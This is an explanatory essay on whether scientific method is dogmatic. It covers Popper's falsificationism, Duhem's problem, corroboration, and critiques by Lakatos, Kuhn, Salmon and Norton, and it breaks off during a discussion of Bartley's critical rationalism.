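# Is scientific method dogmatic? Falsificationism, provisional acceptance and the charge of self-contradiction

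## Popper's proposal and four charges of dogma

Falsificationism is the view that science proceeds by proposing theories that observation could contradict and then trying to refute them. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher who spent most of his career at the London School of Economics, published it in German in 1934. The standard text is the English version, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Popper held that scientists never prove a theory or even make it probable. In his view, they accept it provisionally, for as long as it survives their attempts to refute it, and this readiness to give theories up separates science from dogma. Critics have answered that scientists show no such readiness, or that the demand for it is itself a dogma. Popper's proposal is more complicated than the slogan that one black swan refutes a theory, and much of the dispute concerns those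 complications.

The idea grew out of Popper's comparison of Einstein's theory with those of Freud, Adler and Marx. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the young Popper was briefly a Marxist, volunteered in a clinic of the psychologist Alfred Adler, and heard Einstein lecture. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, and the observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would refute Freud's theory or Adler's. Marxism, in his view, had made real predictions, but when they failed its followers patched the theory until it fitted the facts, which turned it into what he called "reinforced dogmatism". From the start he objected both to theories that rule nothing out and to people who will not let a theory fail.

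### Why one counterexample outweighs a thousand instances

A law of nature covers every place and time. Take the stock example, "all swans are white", and write $S$ for "is a swan" and $W$ for "is white":

$$\forall x\,(Sx \rightarrow Wx)$$

No list of white swans, however long, entails that all swans are white, because the next swan may be black. But one statement of the form $Sa \land \neg Wa$ ("this thing, $a$, is a swan and is not white") contradicts the generalization. The inference is *modus tollens*: if $H$ implies $p$, and $p$ is false, then $H$ is false. Popper built everything else on this asymmetry between verifying and refuting. He had accepted David Hume's argument that no valid inference leads from observed cases to a general law, and the asymmetry allowed observations to count against laws without such an inference.

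It helps to read a law as a prohibition. "All swans are white" rules out non-white swans, and the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines. Unlike a law, a statement that something exists somewhere can be verified but not refuted. A single sighting verifies "there are white ravens", but no search, however long, refutes it.

Popper's demarcation criterion, his rule for telling science from non-science, is falsifiability. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation, even one that never occurs. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) gave the example of a statement that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna on 16 May 1934, between ten and eleven in the morning. There was no such swan, but the statement contradicts the law that all swans are white, and that is enough to make the law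 falsifiable. The claim that "all human actions are selfish" is unfalsifiable because no description of a generous act contradicts it. If someone gives away a fortune, a believer can suppose a hidden selfish motive.

The criterion sorts theories by whether they can be tested, not by whether they are true or meaningful. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is false but is still a scientific theory. Ancient atomism was untestable for most of its history, yet Popper credits it with helping science advance.

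### Duhem's problem

The swan example makes refutation look easier than it is. A theory seldom implies anything observable by itself. An example Popper used to illustrate causal explanation also shows this difficulty. It starts from the law that a thread breaks whenever its load exceeds its tensile strength. To predict that a particular thread will break, one must add that its strength is one pound and that the weight on it is two pounds. If the thread holds, the law may be wrong, but someone may instead have misread the scale or put the wrong label on the reel.

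The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem gave the general point its classic form at the start of the twentieth century. Let $T$ be the theory, $A$ the auxiliary hypotheses (the further assumptions, about instruments or unseen bodies, say, that the prediction needs) and $O$ the predicted observation:

$$(T \land A) \rightarrow O$$

If $O$ fails to appear, *modus tollens* yields only

$$\neg(T \land A), \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \neg T \lor \neg A$$

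At least one of $T$ and $A$ is false, but logic does not determine which. Since $A$ is usually a long list of assumptions, a defender of $T$ has many other things to blame.

Popper recognised this problem, though critics sometimes present it as one he missed. He writes that a failed prediction falsifies the whole system used to derive it, and that often only the investigator's "scientific instinct" suggests which part to change. He adds that the part at fault may be one that everyone thinks harmless, as when Einstein revised the idea of simultaneity. Sometimes there is better guidance. If a bold new hypothesis is added to older laws that keep passing their tests, and one of its own new consequences fails, it is reasonable to suspect the new hypothesis, though the failure does not prove it false.

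A determined defender can go further and save any theory by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, redefining a term (so that a black bird doesn't count as a swan), doubting the experimenter, or promising that a cleverer theorist will one day explain the discrepancy. Popper grants that logic permits all of this, but he forbids it by a rule of method. Scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system *more* testable. A change that rescues the theory without adding anything new to test is ad hoc.

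The rule is harder to apply than to state, as Popper found. His example of a bad auxiliary was the contraction hypothesis of FitzGerald and Lorentz, which held that bodies shorten in the direction of their motion and so reconciled the older physics with an experiment that had gone against it. In 1934 he wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. After the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was a mistake, Popper acknowledged it in a later footnote and claimed only that the hypothesis is less testable than Einstein's special relativity. A hypothesis can therefore be more or less ad hoc, and two competent people can disagree about a case.

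### Basic statements: the jury and the swamp

To refute anything, scientists must also accept not-$O$, which is itself fallible. Popper calls such reports basic statements, meaning statements that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, for instance that a pointer is at rest here. Even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what a person sees at that moment, because "glass" and "water" name things that behave in lawlike ways. Anyone who doubts the statement can deduce further consequences from it and test those, but they can then doubt the results of that test too, so the procedure has no natural end.

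The German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries had argued in the early nineteenth century that there are three options: accept some statements dogmatically, justify each statement by another endlessly, or justify statements by perception. Popper rejects the third because he holds that only statements can justify statements. An experience may lead someone to accept a report, but it cannot justify the report any more than "thumping the table" can. In practice, investigators decide to stop testing when they reach statements that are easy to check and that they can agree on. Popper concedes that these statements have "the character of dogmas", but calls this dogmatism innocuous because anyone who sees a need can resume testing them.

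He compares the decision to a jury's verdict. The jurors settle a question of fact by following a procedure, and the judge then applies the law to what they found. Their agreement does not make the verdict true, and a higher court may overturn it. He also compares science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders never reach rock, but stop driving when the piles seem firm enough to carry the structure for the time being.

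Popper keeps the decision from being arbitrary by requiring a reproducible effect. A few stray reports do not refute a theory. Someone must put forward a modest general claim about what happens, and that claim must itself survive testing. Establishing that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo would be enough to refute "all ravens are black", since other people can go and look.

### Corroboration and provisional acceptance

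Popper calls a theory that keeps passing its tests "corroborated", a word he chose to avoid "confirmed". Corroboration is a theory's record of surviving severe tests up to a given date, and it can't be measured by counting successes. People have seen many black crows and made comparatively few measurements of the charge on the electron, yet Popper judges Robert Millikan's value for that charge to be better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, because it passed much more exacting tests.

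Nor is corroboration a probability, and there is a short argument for this. Suppose that $h_1$ says everything $h_2$ says and something more, as "all swans are white" does compared with "all Austrian swans are white". Then on any evidence $e$,

$$P(h_1 \mid e) \le P(h_2 \mid e)$$

A scientist who wanted only high probability would do best to claim very little. Popper instead wants theories with a great deal of content, which can be wrong in more ways. He accepts that a theory's good record does not guarantee its future success. In a 1972 note, he wrote that argument can justify *preferring* the better-corroborated theory, but never believing that it is true or probably true. He called acting on this preference "risky but rational".

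Provisional acceptance means using a theory as the best available while remaining ready to give it up, though not at the first sign of trouble. Under one of Popper's sample rules, anyone who declares a theory finally verified has left the game of science. Under another, once a theory has proved itself, scientists may not drop it without a good reason, such as a failed prediction or a rival that is easier to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Popper expected scientists to keep theories in the face of some conflicting evidence, but his rules do not specify how much or for how long.

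### The criterion and the conduct

Popper complained that "an entire literature" rests on confusing two questions. The first is his logical criterion, which asks whether a theory contradicts some possible basic statement. This question is about statements, and Duhem's problem does not affect it. The second is whether anyone can prove conclusively that a theory is false, and Popper always held that no one can.

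He did not think the lack of proof mattered much in practice. His example was J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which the positive charge was spread throughout the atom. When Ernest Rutherford's students fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf, about one in twenty thousand bounced back. Thomson's model did not make this logically impossible, but Rutherford found it about as credible as an artillery shell rebounding from tissue paper, and he proposed the nuclear atom instead.

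Because logic alone always allows a theory to be saved from falsification, Popper needs rules of conduct as well as a logical criterion. The highest rule is that no other rule of scientific procedure may protect any statement against falsification. Even a theory that meets the criterion can be held dogmatically. Classical mechanics, Popper writes, may be "scientific" to any degree you like, but people who defend it until someone conclusively disproves it are upholding it dogmatically. Since no one can ever conclusively disprove a theory, they would defend it for ever.

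Popper compares these rules to those of chess rather than treating them as findings, and he calls his criterion a proposal for a convention. He admits that "value judgments and predilections" guided him, and defends the proposal by pointing to the problems it helps to clear up. He later added that the history of science cannot refute a theory of method, which is partly a proposal about how to behave. But he also made a factual claim that historians can check, namely that refutations have played a leading role in that history, and he listed cases from the ancient Greek atomists onwards.

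### What "dogma" means

The word "dogma" has not always been an insult. Paul and Stoeger (2024), in *Dogmatism*, trace it from Greek philosophy, where it was neutral, to the early Royal Society, whose members treated dogmatizing as a vice that experiment would cure, and then to Enlightenment writers who equated it with believing on authority. Older uses survive, as in 1957, when the biologist Francis Crick gave the name "central dogma" of molecular biology to his hypothesis that once information has passed into protein, it cannot get out again. He meant a plausible general principle that had not yet been confirmed, so we can't tell from the label alone whether anyone was shielding the idea from criticism.

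As a reproach, "dogma" means a claim that people hold, teach or enforce in a way that protects it from criticism. The protection may come from an attitude, as when a physicist dismisses every result that counts against a favourite theory. It may come from the claim itself, as with the claim that everyone always acts selfishly, which no observation could contradict however open-minded its believers are. Or it may come from an institution, such as a church, a journal or a funding body, that penalises dissent. Each can occur without the others. People have been dogmatic about classical mechanics even though it is highly testable, and an institution can enforce a claim that many of its members privately doubt.

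Popper's critics have used the word in all these ways. Their complaints come down to four charges:

1. The criterion fails its own test. No observation could contradict the rule that scientific theories must be falsifiable, so by Popper's standard the rule is not science, and those who insist on it are insisting on a dogma.
2. Openness to criticism rests on faith. Critical rationalism, Popper's wider philosophy, holds that to be rational is to be open to criticism, in science and outside it; but arguments for this can move only people who have already decided to listen to arguments.
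3. Scientists in fact hold their theories dogmatically, and may do better science for it. Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", which takes a shared framework for granted, and Imre Lakatos's "research programmes", which protect their central claims, are both descriptions of researchers doing what Popper's rules seem to forbid.
4. Falsifiability has become a dogma that scientists and institutions impose on research. They use it to dismiss work that ought to stand or fall on other grounds.

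## Does the falsifiability criterion pass its own test?

In 1992 the science journalist John Horgan asked Popper whether his falsification concept was itself falsifiable. According to Horgan (2023) in *The Popper Paradox*, Popper gently told him it was "a silly question" and complained that people in philosophy seminars greet every new idea by saying it fails its own criterion. Popper explained that falsification is "unempirical" and belongs to philosophy, or "meta-science", rather than to science.

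Horgan also had a complaint about Popper's behaviour. Other philosophers had told him beforehand that this opponent of dogmatism was almost pathologically dogmatic. Popper said in the interview that he welcomed criticism, except from people who went on with it after he had answered them, and students who did that had to leave his class. This is a charge about a man's attitude, and it could be true even if his criterion had nothing wrong with it. The logical charge needs an argument of its own:

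1. A theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it.
2. No possible observation would contradict premise 1.
3. So premise 1 is not a scientific theory.
4. It is dogmatic to insist on anything that is not a scientific theory.
5. So it is dogmatic to insist on premise 1.

Popper accepted the first three lines and rejected the fourth. He thought that people can argue rationally about mathematics, ethics and philosophy, none of which is empirical science, and he counted his criterion as philosophy. Without line 4, the argument shows only that a definition of science is not itself science, which is no more a flaw than the definition of "mammal" not being a mammal.

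One could instead try to save the criterion by denying line 2 and treating the criterion as a description of what scientists do. A survey of their work could then contradict it, so it would pass its own test. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, rejects this "naturalistic" view of method. He objects that the surveyor must first decide whom to count as a scientist, a decision that cannot be made by survey. People who hold this view, he says, think they have discovered a fact when they have only proposed a convention. Because they don't recognise it as a proposal, they don't argue about it, and so the convention is "liable to turn into a dogma".

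### The verification principle

Horgan's question is a serious problem for the logical positivists, the philosophers and scientists who gathered in the Vienna Circle in the 1920s and 1930s. According to their verification principle, a statement has meaning only if logic alone settles whether it is true or if observation could verify it. The principle is not a truth of logic, because people can deny it without contradicting themselves, and no observation could verify it. It is therefore meaningless by its own standard, so it can't be a reason for anything. The positivists had in effect committed themselves to a version of line 4, since they allowed no meaningful statements outside logic and empirical science.

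They could avoid this problem by offering the principle as a recommendation about how to use language, as Rudolf Carnap came to do, because a recommendation need not be true or verifiable. Popper objected to how the principle works once people adopt it. Anyone can dismiss an awkward question by choosing a narrow enough meaning for "meaning", and can then dismiss objections to that choice in the same way, so that what Popper calls the "dogma of meaning" is "elevated forever above the battle".

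Falsifiability was never a theory of meaning, though readers have often taken it for a rival one, which would expose it to the same trouble. A contributor to an exchange in The New York Review of Books (1974) pointed out that Popper had rejected this reading in print several times, and that he could call the theories of Hegel, Marx or Freud untestable without calling them nonsense. An obituary of Popper in Radical Philosophy blames Carnap and Carl Hempel for the confusion. It argues that falsifiability cannot be the test of meaning, because the denial of a meaningful statement must also be meaningful, but the denial of a falsifiable theory need not be falsifiable. For instance, denying that all swans are white amounts to claiming that a swan of another colour exists, which no search can refute.

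### Under what conditions would Popper give it up?

Popper avoids self-refutation by treating the criterion as a proposal, but no fact can show a proposal to be false, and anyone who dislikes his can propose another. He accepts this and defends his proposal only on the grounds that it is fruitful. He even quotes the Viennese mathematician Karl Menger, who wrote that "definitions are dogmas" and that new insight comes only from the conclusions people draw from them.

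Popper did say how someone might criticise such a proposal. Scientists can work out what it implies and see whether it fits their own idea of what they are trying to do. Philosophers can check whether its consequences expose contradictions in older theories of knowledge, and whether it leads to similar contradictions itself. Popper treated the principle of induction in this way. He compared a set of rules that contained the principle with a set that did not, and dropped it because he thought it unnecessary and a source of contradictions. He did not think it mattered whether scientists use it. But he held that people can reasonably discuss a convention only if they share some purpose, and that the choice of a purpose "goes beyond rational argument". He would have had little left to say to someone who wanted only dependable engineering from science and did not care for bold theories.

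Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics and a great admirer of his, thought this was not good enough. Popper had demanded that Freudians say in advance what would make them give up psychoanalysis, so Lakatos asked what would make Popper give up his demarcation criterion. By then Popper had adopted the view of his former student W. W. Bartley that a rational person holds every position open to criticism, but Lakatos found this empty unless someone said what the criticism would be.

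Lakatos then supplied a test himself. Observations of nature cannot contradict a definition, so he instead used leading scientists' verdicts on particular pieces of work, which he called "basic value judgments". Examples are the judgments that Newton's mechanics was a great achievement and that a certain theorist was a crank. He argued that scientists have never agreed on a general definition of science, but for two centuries they have agreed rather well about single cases. In *Beyond footnotes*, a study of Lakatos's use of history, Schindler points out another advantage. Many philosophers think it a fallacy to test a norm against bare facts, but these verdicts are already normative. Besides, Popper had begun in the same way, by looking for a definition that would admit Newton and Einstein and exclude astrology, Freud and the Marxism of his day.

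Popper tells scientists to reject a theory if it contradicts a basic statement they accept. Lakatos based a test for definitions of science on this rule. He proposed, for the sake of argument, that philosophers should reject a definition if it condemns work that the scientific elite accepts as good.

Lakatos first put Popper's question for the Freudians to the Newtonians. What observation would make them give up Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation, rather than just one Newtonian explanation of one event? He thought they would hardly know what to say. If Freudians are dishonest because they can't answer, then so are Newtonians, and no respected scientist believes that. Popper could weaken his demand and ask only that scientists be ready to give up some part of the whole system, including its auxiliary hypotheses. Lakatos replied that this lets a clever theorist rescue a favourite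 theory by adjusting some obscure assumption at its edge. Good researchers would fail even the weaker demand, because they routinely set known anomalies aside for later, as they did with the orbit of Mercury.

He also gave examples that concern contradiction. Popper said that scientists must reject a theory that contradicts itself. His logic is sound, because any statement $q$ follows from $p \land \neg p$, so a self-contradictory theory rules nothing out. Yet mathematicians went on using infinitesimals after Bishop Berkeley attacked them as incoherent, and they kept set theory when the first paradoxes appeared in it. Physicists used Paul Dirac's delta functions for years before Laurent Schwartz gave them a consistent foundation. Niels Bohr's 1913 paper on the atom combined new rules for electrons with Maxwell's electrodynamics, which those rules contradict. Lakatos said that editors would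 never have published it if they had followed Popper's rules.

So falsificationism fails the test, and Lakatos went on to show that its rivals fail too. Inductivists hold that science generalises from facts. Their best example was Newton's law of gravitation, but Duhem had shown that Newton did not obtain it that way. Conventionalists hold that scientists replace a cumbersome system with a simpler one. Their best example was Copernicus's system, which historians now think was at least as complicated as Ptolemy's. Lakatos's own account, on which no single experiment can immediately defeat a research programme, has trouble with the experiments that overthrew the parity principle (that nature treats left and right alike), because these had an immediate impact. He concluded that human judgments are never completely rational and that any general rule will conflict with some of the judgments people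 actually made.

A test that every candidate fails cannot help us choose between them. Lakatos had adopted it only to see where it led, and he now replaced it. He proposed that philosophers should give up a definition of science only for a better one. A better definition makes sense of more of the verdicts scientists have reached, including some that nobody had in mind when framing it, and may even lead people to revise a few. By this measure, Popper had improved on his predecessors. They had excluded the theory of phlogiston (the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies release) from the history of science as a superstition, while Popper's criterion classed it as a scientific theory that turned out to be false. Lakatos claimed that his own account was better still because it could explain why sensible people keep working on theories that face counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia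 of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he counted it in favour of a theory of rationality if it could show that the history of science was relatively rational.

Lakatos could now answer his own question by saying that he would give up his criterion when someone produced one that did better by this measure. He admitted that he had not said when he would give up the measure, "but one must always stop somewhere". Popper had said much the same about basic statements, and in both cases the regress stops with a decision that remains open to challenge.

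### Popper's answer

In his 1974 "Replies to My Critics", Popper denied that Newton's theory and Freud's were in the same position. He said it is easy to describe events that would contradict Newton's theory, such as apples rising from the ground and dancing round the branches they had fallen from, or the moon going off at a tangent. He knew of no human behaviour that would contradict Freud's. He also distinguished anomalies, which don't refute a theory, from crucial experiments, which do. Lakatos called that distinction an ad hoc manoeuvre, since Popper could not say in general terms which failed predictions count as anomalies and which as refutations.

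I think is not needed to see that they were partly talking past each other.

The dancing apples show that Newton's theory rules something out, which is all the logical criterion requires. They do not show how a Newtonian would respond to them, and a sensible one would look for wires or magnets before giving up gravity. Lakatos's evidence bears on Popper's rules of conduct, where it is strong. Popper could reply that how scientists behave cannot refute a rule about how they should behave. He told Horgan something similar, that nobody can see what science is without some idea of what it should be, and that scientists always fall short. But his own test of fruitfulness starts by asking whether scientists recognise their aims in his definition. If the best scientists regularly break the rules that go with the definition and are glad they did, that counts against it by his own standard.

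### Kuhn's objection to the historical test

Thomas Kuhn objected that Lakatos was not testing anything against history, and called his historical accounts "philosophy fabricating examples". Lakatos had divided the past into "internal" history, which is whatever comes out as rational under a given definition of science, and "external" history, which is the rest and which he left to psychology and sociology. He suggested that a writer might tell the internal story in the main text and use footnotes to record how the actual events "misbehaved". In this spirit he included electron spin in Bohr's research programme, although Bohr had not thought of it. He also wrote as if the chemist William Prout had known that the atomic weight of chlorine was 35.5 and had defied the figure. As Schindler notes, Prout believed that it was 36, and Lakatos put that in a footnote.

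Testing falsificationism against the internal history that falsificationists write is circular, because they picked out the events that fit, so it will pass. It is bound to fail against its external history, which consists of the events that do not fit. And a history that inductivists have written to suit themselves begs the question against it. Lakatos did not answer in the volume that carried Kuhn's comments, which he said had arrived too late because of "the vagaries of the British Postal Service". He later described the remark about footnotes as an unsuccessful joke.

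Schindler thinks that part of the test survives. Philosophers can start from a common stock of historical facts, which nobody has yet sorted into internal and external, and should prefer the definition that explains more of them as rational. Because neither side has written the evidence to suit itself, the test is no longer circular. Kuhn doubted in 1980 that any such neutral stock exists, because historians interpret at every step. He agreed, though, that better histories tend to give a central role to more of the evidence. Schindler replies that observation in science also depends on theory, and scientists still manage to test theories.

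Counting episodes is also difficult because some matter more than others, and Schindler concedes that people will dispute the weights. A definition so lax that everything scientists ever did satisfied it would also get the highest score. Lakatos tried to guard against this by requiring a good definition to predict new verdicts, but it is unclear what he counted as new. His favourite success was that, on his account, physicists were right to keep Newton's theory despite Mercury's orbit, but everyone already knew that they had kept it.

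Even so, the comparison gives critics something to dispute, and a position open to such criticism is not a dogma merely because no observation could contradict it. In *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, a reply to a critic of Popper, the philosopher J. C. Lester likewise insists that the case for falsificationism is an argument, "not advanced as an axiom or a dogma". The argument rests on the asymmetry between verifying a law and refuting it, and anyone who disagrees should say where it goes wrong.

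### Why rely on a theory that has passed its tests?

Popper wrote that philosophers will accept his definition only if they can accept its consequences. Many cannot accept its implication that corroboration, which is a report on past tests, does not make a theory's next prediction any more likely to come true. This seems to leave no reason to prefer an aeroplane designed using a well-corroborated theory to one designed using an untested theory.

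In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton explains why Popper took this position. Inferring laws from past cases requires a principle of induction, which is not a truth of logic. Using experience to support that principle is another induction, which needs a higher-order principle, and so on without end. Other philosophers of the time saw the difficulty and kept induction anyway. Hans Reichenbach compared the scientist to a man who casts his net in unknown waters because he will certainly catch nothing if he doesn't. Norton thinks Popper responded more rigorously by asking whether science could do without induction if nobody could justify it.

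The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1981 that falsificationism cannot give people a reason to act on a theory's predictions. Scientists make some predictions to test theories, but people who use predictions to decide what to do need a reason to believe them. Popper can tell them only that nobody has refuted the theory so far. Norton remarks that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, would find it hard to persuade anyone to act on predictions if that were all it could say for them.

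A simple case shows how deep the problem goes. Write $F(t)$ for "steel of this grade holds this load at time $t$", and let $t_0$ be midnight tonight. Compare two theories:

$$T:\ \forall t\, F(t) \qquad\qquad T^{*}:\ F(t) \text{ for all } t \le t_0, \text{ and } \neg F(t) \text{ for all } t > t_0$$

$T^{*}$ would have passed every test that $T$ has passed, yet no engineer would take it seriously. Popper can object that $T^{*}$ solves no problem and contains an arbitrary exception, but it is still falsifiable, since anyone can test it tomorrow. Disliking arbitrary exceptions is no reason to expect the steel to hold tomorrow, unless one also assumes that such exceptions are unlikely in nature.

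Popper fell back on the preference he had called "risky but rational". People who have to act must choose some theory, and he knew of nothing more rational to guide them than a well-conducted critical discussion, though he said nobody could have good reasons for expecting the choice to turn out well. His colleague John Watkins tried to make this more palatable by distinguishing two kinds of scepticism. He thought it unavoidable that all statements about the world are equally uncertain, but he rejected the view that nobody ever has a good reason to prefer one such statement to another. Lakatos replied that Watkins's preference has force only for people who are already playing Popper's game. If two theories are equally uncertain, it is hard to see what reason anyone could have to think one is nearer the truth.

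David Miller, a former assistant of Popper's and his least compromising defender, rejects the demand itself. He argues that nobody has good reasons of the kind Salmon wants, and that inductivists cannot supply them either. In his view, tests are worth carrying out because a theory may fail them, but a theory gains nothing by passing. He thinks people deciding what to do should put forward proposals, look for objections and act on a proposal that survives. This position is consistent, and Miller does not overstate what it offers. But no observation yet counts against $T^{*}$ either. Miller can object that $T^{*}$ conflicts with $T$, which engineers have already adopted, but a believer in $T^{*}$ can equally object that $T$ conflicts with $T^{*}$.

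Lakatos asked Popper for a smaller concession, a "whiff" of inductivism. He wanted a principle that success by the rules of science is a fallible sign that theories are getting closer to the truth, as birds above the ship were a sign of land to Columbus's crew. Without some such link, Lakatos said, "corroborated" is only a title of honour in a game. Popper's regress is a problem for people who claim to have established a principle of induction, but Lakatos offered his as a conjecture. He admitted that it was thin. No observation could refute it, since only God could compare our best theories with the truth, and it was close to ad hoc, since he had introduced it to explain why the game is worth playing. But Popper lets scientists accept a basic statement without proof until someone challenges it, and Lakatos saw no reason to treat his principle more harshly.

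### Whether Popper was already using induction

Norton argues that Popper's method depends on induction from the start. He takes two of his points from Reichenbach's 1935 review of Popper's book. The first is that observation reports are never certain, so a refutation is only as probable as the report behind it. The second is that scientists replace a refuted theory by picking a promising candidate, which is a judgment of probability. Popperians treat the observation report as one more conjecture, as Lester does when he writes that it is "conjectures all the way down", and they can say the same about the choice of a candidate.

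Another of Norton's points is harder to dismiss. Popper counts a successful prediction as corroboration only if it was risky, meaning that without the theory "we should have expected" something else. Saying what people should have expected requires rational predictions from older theories, and Salmon complained that Popper has none to offer. A Popperian can reply that "expected" means only that the older theory implied a different result. This reply works for the bending of starlight in 1919, where Newton's physics gave a different figure, but fails where no rival theory made a definite prediction and people were relying on what usually happens.

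The size of a decision raises a further problem. Suppose that a sea wall costs $C$ and would prevent a flood that would do damage $L$. On the usual reckoning a government should build it if

$$pL > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the flood. A ranking of theories by corroboration does not supply $p$. A climate model may supply it, and Popper has no objection to theories that predict probabilities. What he cannot supply is a figure for how far to trust the model. The IPCC's authors do rate their findings. Norton describes their scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100 per cent, and which draws on expert judgment as well as statistics. They also call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Norton takes this as evidence that scientists do not regard their best-supported results as merely unrefuted. He grants that even the strongest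 evidence leaves error possible in principle. He could therefore agree with Popper that scientists should stay ready to give a theory up. They disagree about whether the evidence gives anyone a reason to trust the theory in the meantime.

Philosophers who have tried to turn corroboration into a number have not closed this gap. Popper devised a formula for it, but he also argued that a universal law has zero logical probability on any evidence we might have. Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, showed that the formula cannot be applied if that is true. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, takes up the same difficulty in statistics, where it is unclear how far failing to refute a hypothesis gives a reason to accept it. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, stresses that one cannot tell whether a theory has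 passed a test without estimating the uncertainty in both the prediction and the observation. A predicted value of 10.0 and a measured value of 10.3 conflict if the combined uncertainty is 0.05 and agree if it is 0.5. He adds that any measure of corroboration must change with time, because new observations may falsify a theory that passed all its earlier tests. This makes "provisional" more exact, but a dated score still describes only past tests.

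Norton's own solution is to reject the assumption, shared by Popper and his opponents, that induction needs a single rule covering every subject. He thinks particular facts justify particular inferences. Chemists who have melted a few samples of an element can infer the melting point of the rest because samples of the same element generally behave alike, whereas biologists who have weighed a few birds can't infer the weight of the rest so easily. If there is no universal principle to justify, Popper's regress of ever higher principles can't start. A Popperian will ask how chemists know that samples of an element behave alike. If they know it by another induction, which depends on another fact, there is still a chain of justifications, and Norton has to show that it does not go on forever.

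## Is the choice to be rational an act of faith?

In chapter 24 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper defends argument against irrationalists, who would rather settle important questions by feeling or loyalty. He admits, however, that rationalism depends on an "irrational faith in reason", a phrase critics have quoted ever since.

The admission matters more than the complaint that falsifiability is not falsifiable. Popper could dismiss that complaint because his criterion only defined science, but by "rationalism" he meant an attitude to every question, including moral and political ones. He summed it up as "I may be wrong and you may be right", and added that with an effort both of us may get nearer to the truth.

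### The argument of 1945

Kogawara (2011) sets out Popper's reasoning step by step in *A Transformation of Critical Rationalism*. The reasoning starts from an older and more ambitious view, which Popper calls comprehensive or uncritical rationalism. This view holds that we should accept nothing that we cannot defend by argument or experience.

Any defence of the rule would have to use argument or experience, so it would be circular. For example, the claim that people who follow the rule make fewer mistakes than people who don't is an appeal to experience, and it carries weight only with those who already let experience decide. The rule therefore forbids its own followers to accept it, much as the verification principle is meaningless by its own standard. Kogawara adds that nobody could follow the rule anyway, because every argument needs premises, and anyone who argues for the premises needs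 further ones.

Popper also observed that no argument will persuade people who have decided not to listen to arguments. He concluded that people adopt the rationalist attitude through some decision, belief or habit that argument did not produce, and he was willing to call this step irrational. He used the name "critical rationalism" for the form of rationalism that includes this admission, and described that position as a "minimum concession to irrationalism".

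Only the first of these two points is a serious objection, because it refutes the comprehensive rule. The second is about who can be persuaded, and it holds for any subject. Someone who refuses to look at tide tables will not learn from them when the tide comes in, but the tables are still useful to everyone else. Likewise, even if argument cannot convert the irrationalist, people who do listen to arguments may still have reason to go on doing so.

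Popper treated the choice of whether to be rational as a moral decision and asked where each option leads. He argued that people cannot feel the same emotions towards everybody, so those who rely on emotion will divide mankind into friends and foes and eventually settle their differences by violence. People who think that anyone may be mistaken, themselves included, have a reason to listen to everyone and to answer to those their actions affect. Popper granted that these consequences do not determine the choice, but thought that considering them keeps us from choosing blindly.

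Kogawara replies that this comparison of consequences will persuade only people who are already prepared to listen to it, which is the point about persuasion again. A better objection, from Cornelissen (2014) in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, is that picturing the consequences of a decision is not enough. We also need a standard for judging which are acceptable, and Popper says that such standards are themselves our decisions. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas concluded that Popper was close to "decisionism", the view that reason has no say in our ultimate political choices. Popper would have hated that description, but he encouraged it by using the phrase "irrational faith".

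### "You too"

Popper's former student Bartley thought that the concession gave far too much away. He had met an argument among Protestant theologians, who used it to defend their commitment to Christ without having to give evidence for it. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962) he called it the *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too":

1. Nobody can justify everything they believe, so everyone, the rationalist included, starts from some commitment made without argument.
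2. The rationalist's starting point therefore has no better standing than anyone else's.
3. So nobody is entitled to criticise another person's starting point.

The believer can now answer any objection with "I simply have a different faith", as Rowbottom (2005) puts it in *The Empirical Stance vs. The Critical Attitude*. Even Popper seemed to have conceded line 1.

Line 1 is hard to deny if everything needs a justification. Each reason for a belief then needs a reason of its own, and the series either never ends, goes round in a circle, or stops somewhere arbitrary. Kogawara illustrates the circle with Descartes's remark that we must believe in God because Scripture teaches it, and must believe Scripture because it comes from God. The German philosopher Hans Albert named the three-way problem the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who said he had pulled himself out of a swamp by his own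 hair. It closely resembles the three options that Fries had offered for observation reports.

The later lines of argument are weaker. Someone whose commitments contradict each other has a problem, whoever points it out and whatever the critic believes. Agassi (2012), also a student of Popper's, observes in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified* that fideists, who say that belief must ultimately rest on faith, usually hold the faith of their parents. When asked why, they mention convenience or the stability of society, which are reasons for a choice they said was beyond reason. And if the choice really is arbitrary, it doesn't have to be permanent, since a person could choose again every morning.

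Agassi concedes that everybody leaves some assumption unexamined now and then. The fideist deliberately leaves the same assumption unexamined for good. This distinction seems right, and it blocks the inference from line 1 to line 3, because someone who has to start from an assumption can still examine it later.

### Bartley's answer

Bartley tried to show that a rationalist need not make Popper's concession at all. He argued that Popper had given up the demand for justification in science but returned to it when he considered rationalism itself. Popper noticed that nobody can justify the rationalist attitude and concluded that it must be irrational, which follows only if "rational" means "justified".

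Being rational could instead mean being open to criticism. Criticism and justification usually come together, because a critic who says "that's wrong" is soon asked for reasons, and then for reasons for those reasons. Bartley separated the two. On Kogawara's account, he saw criticism as mostly pointing out that two statements cannot both be true, which a critic can do without proving either statement or deciding which to reject.

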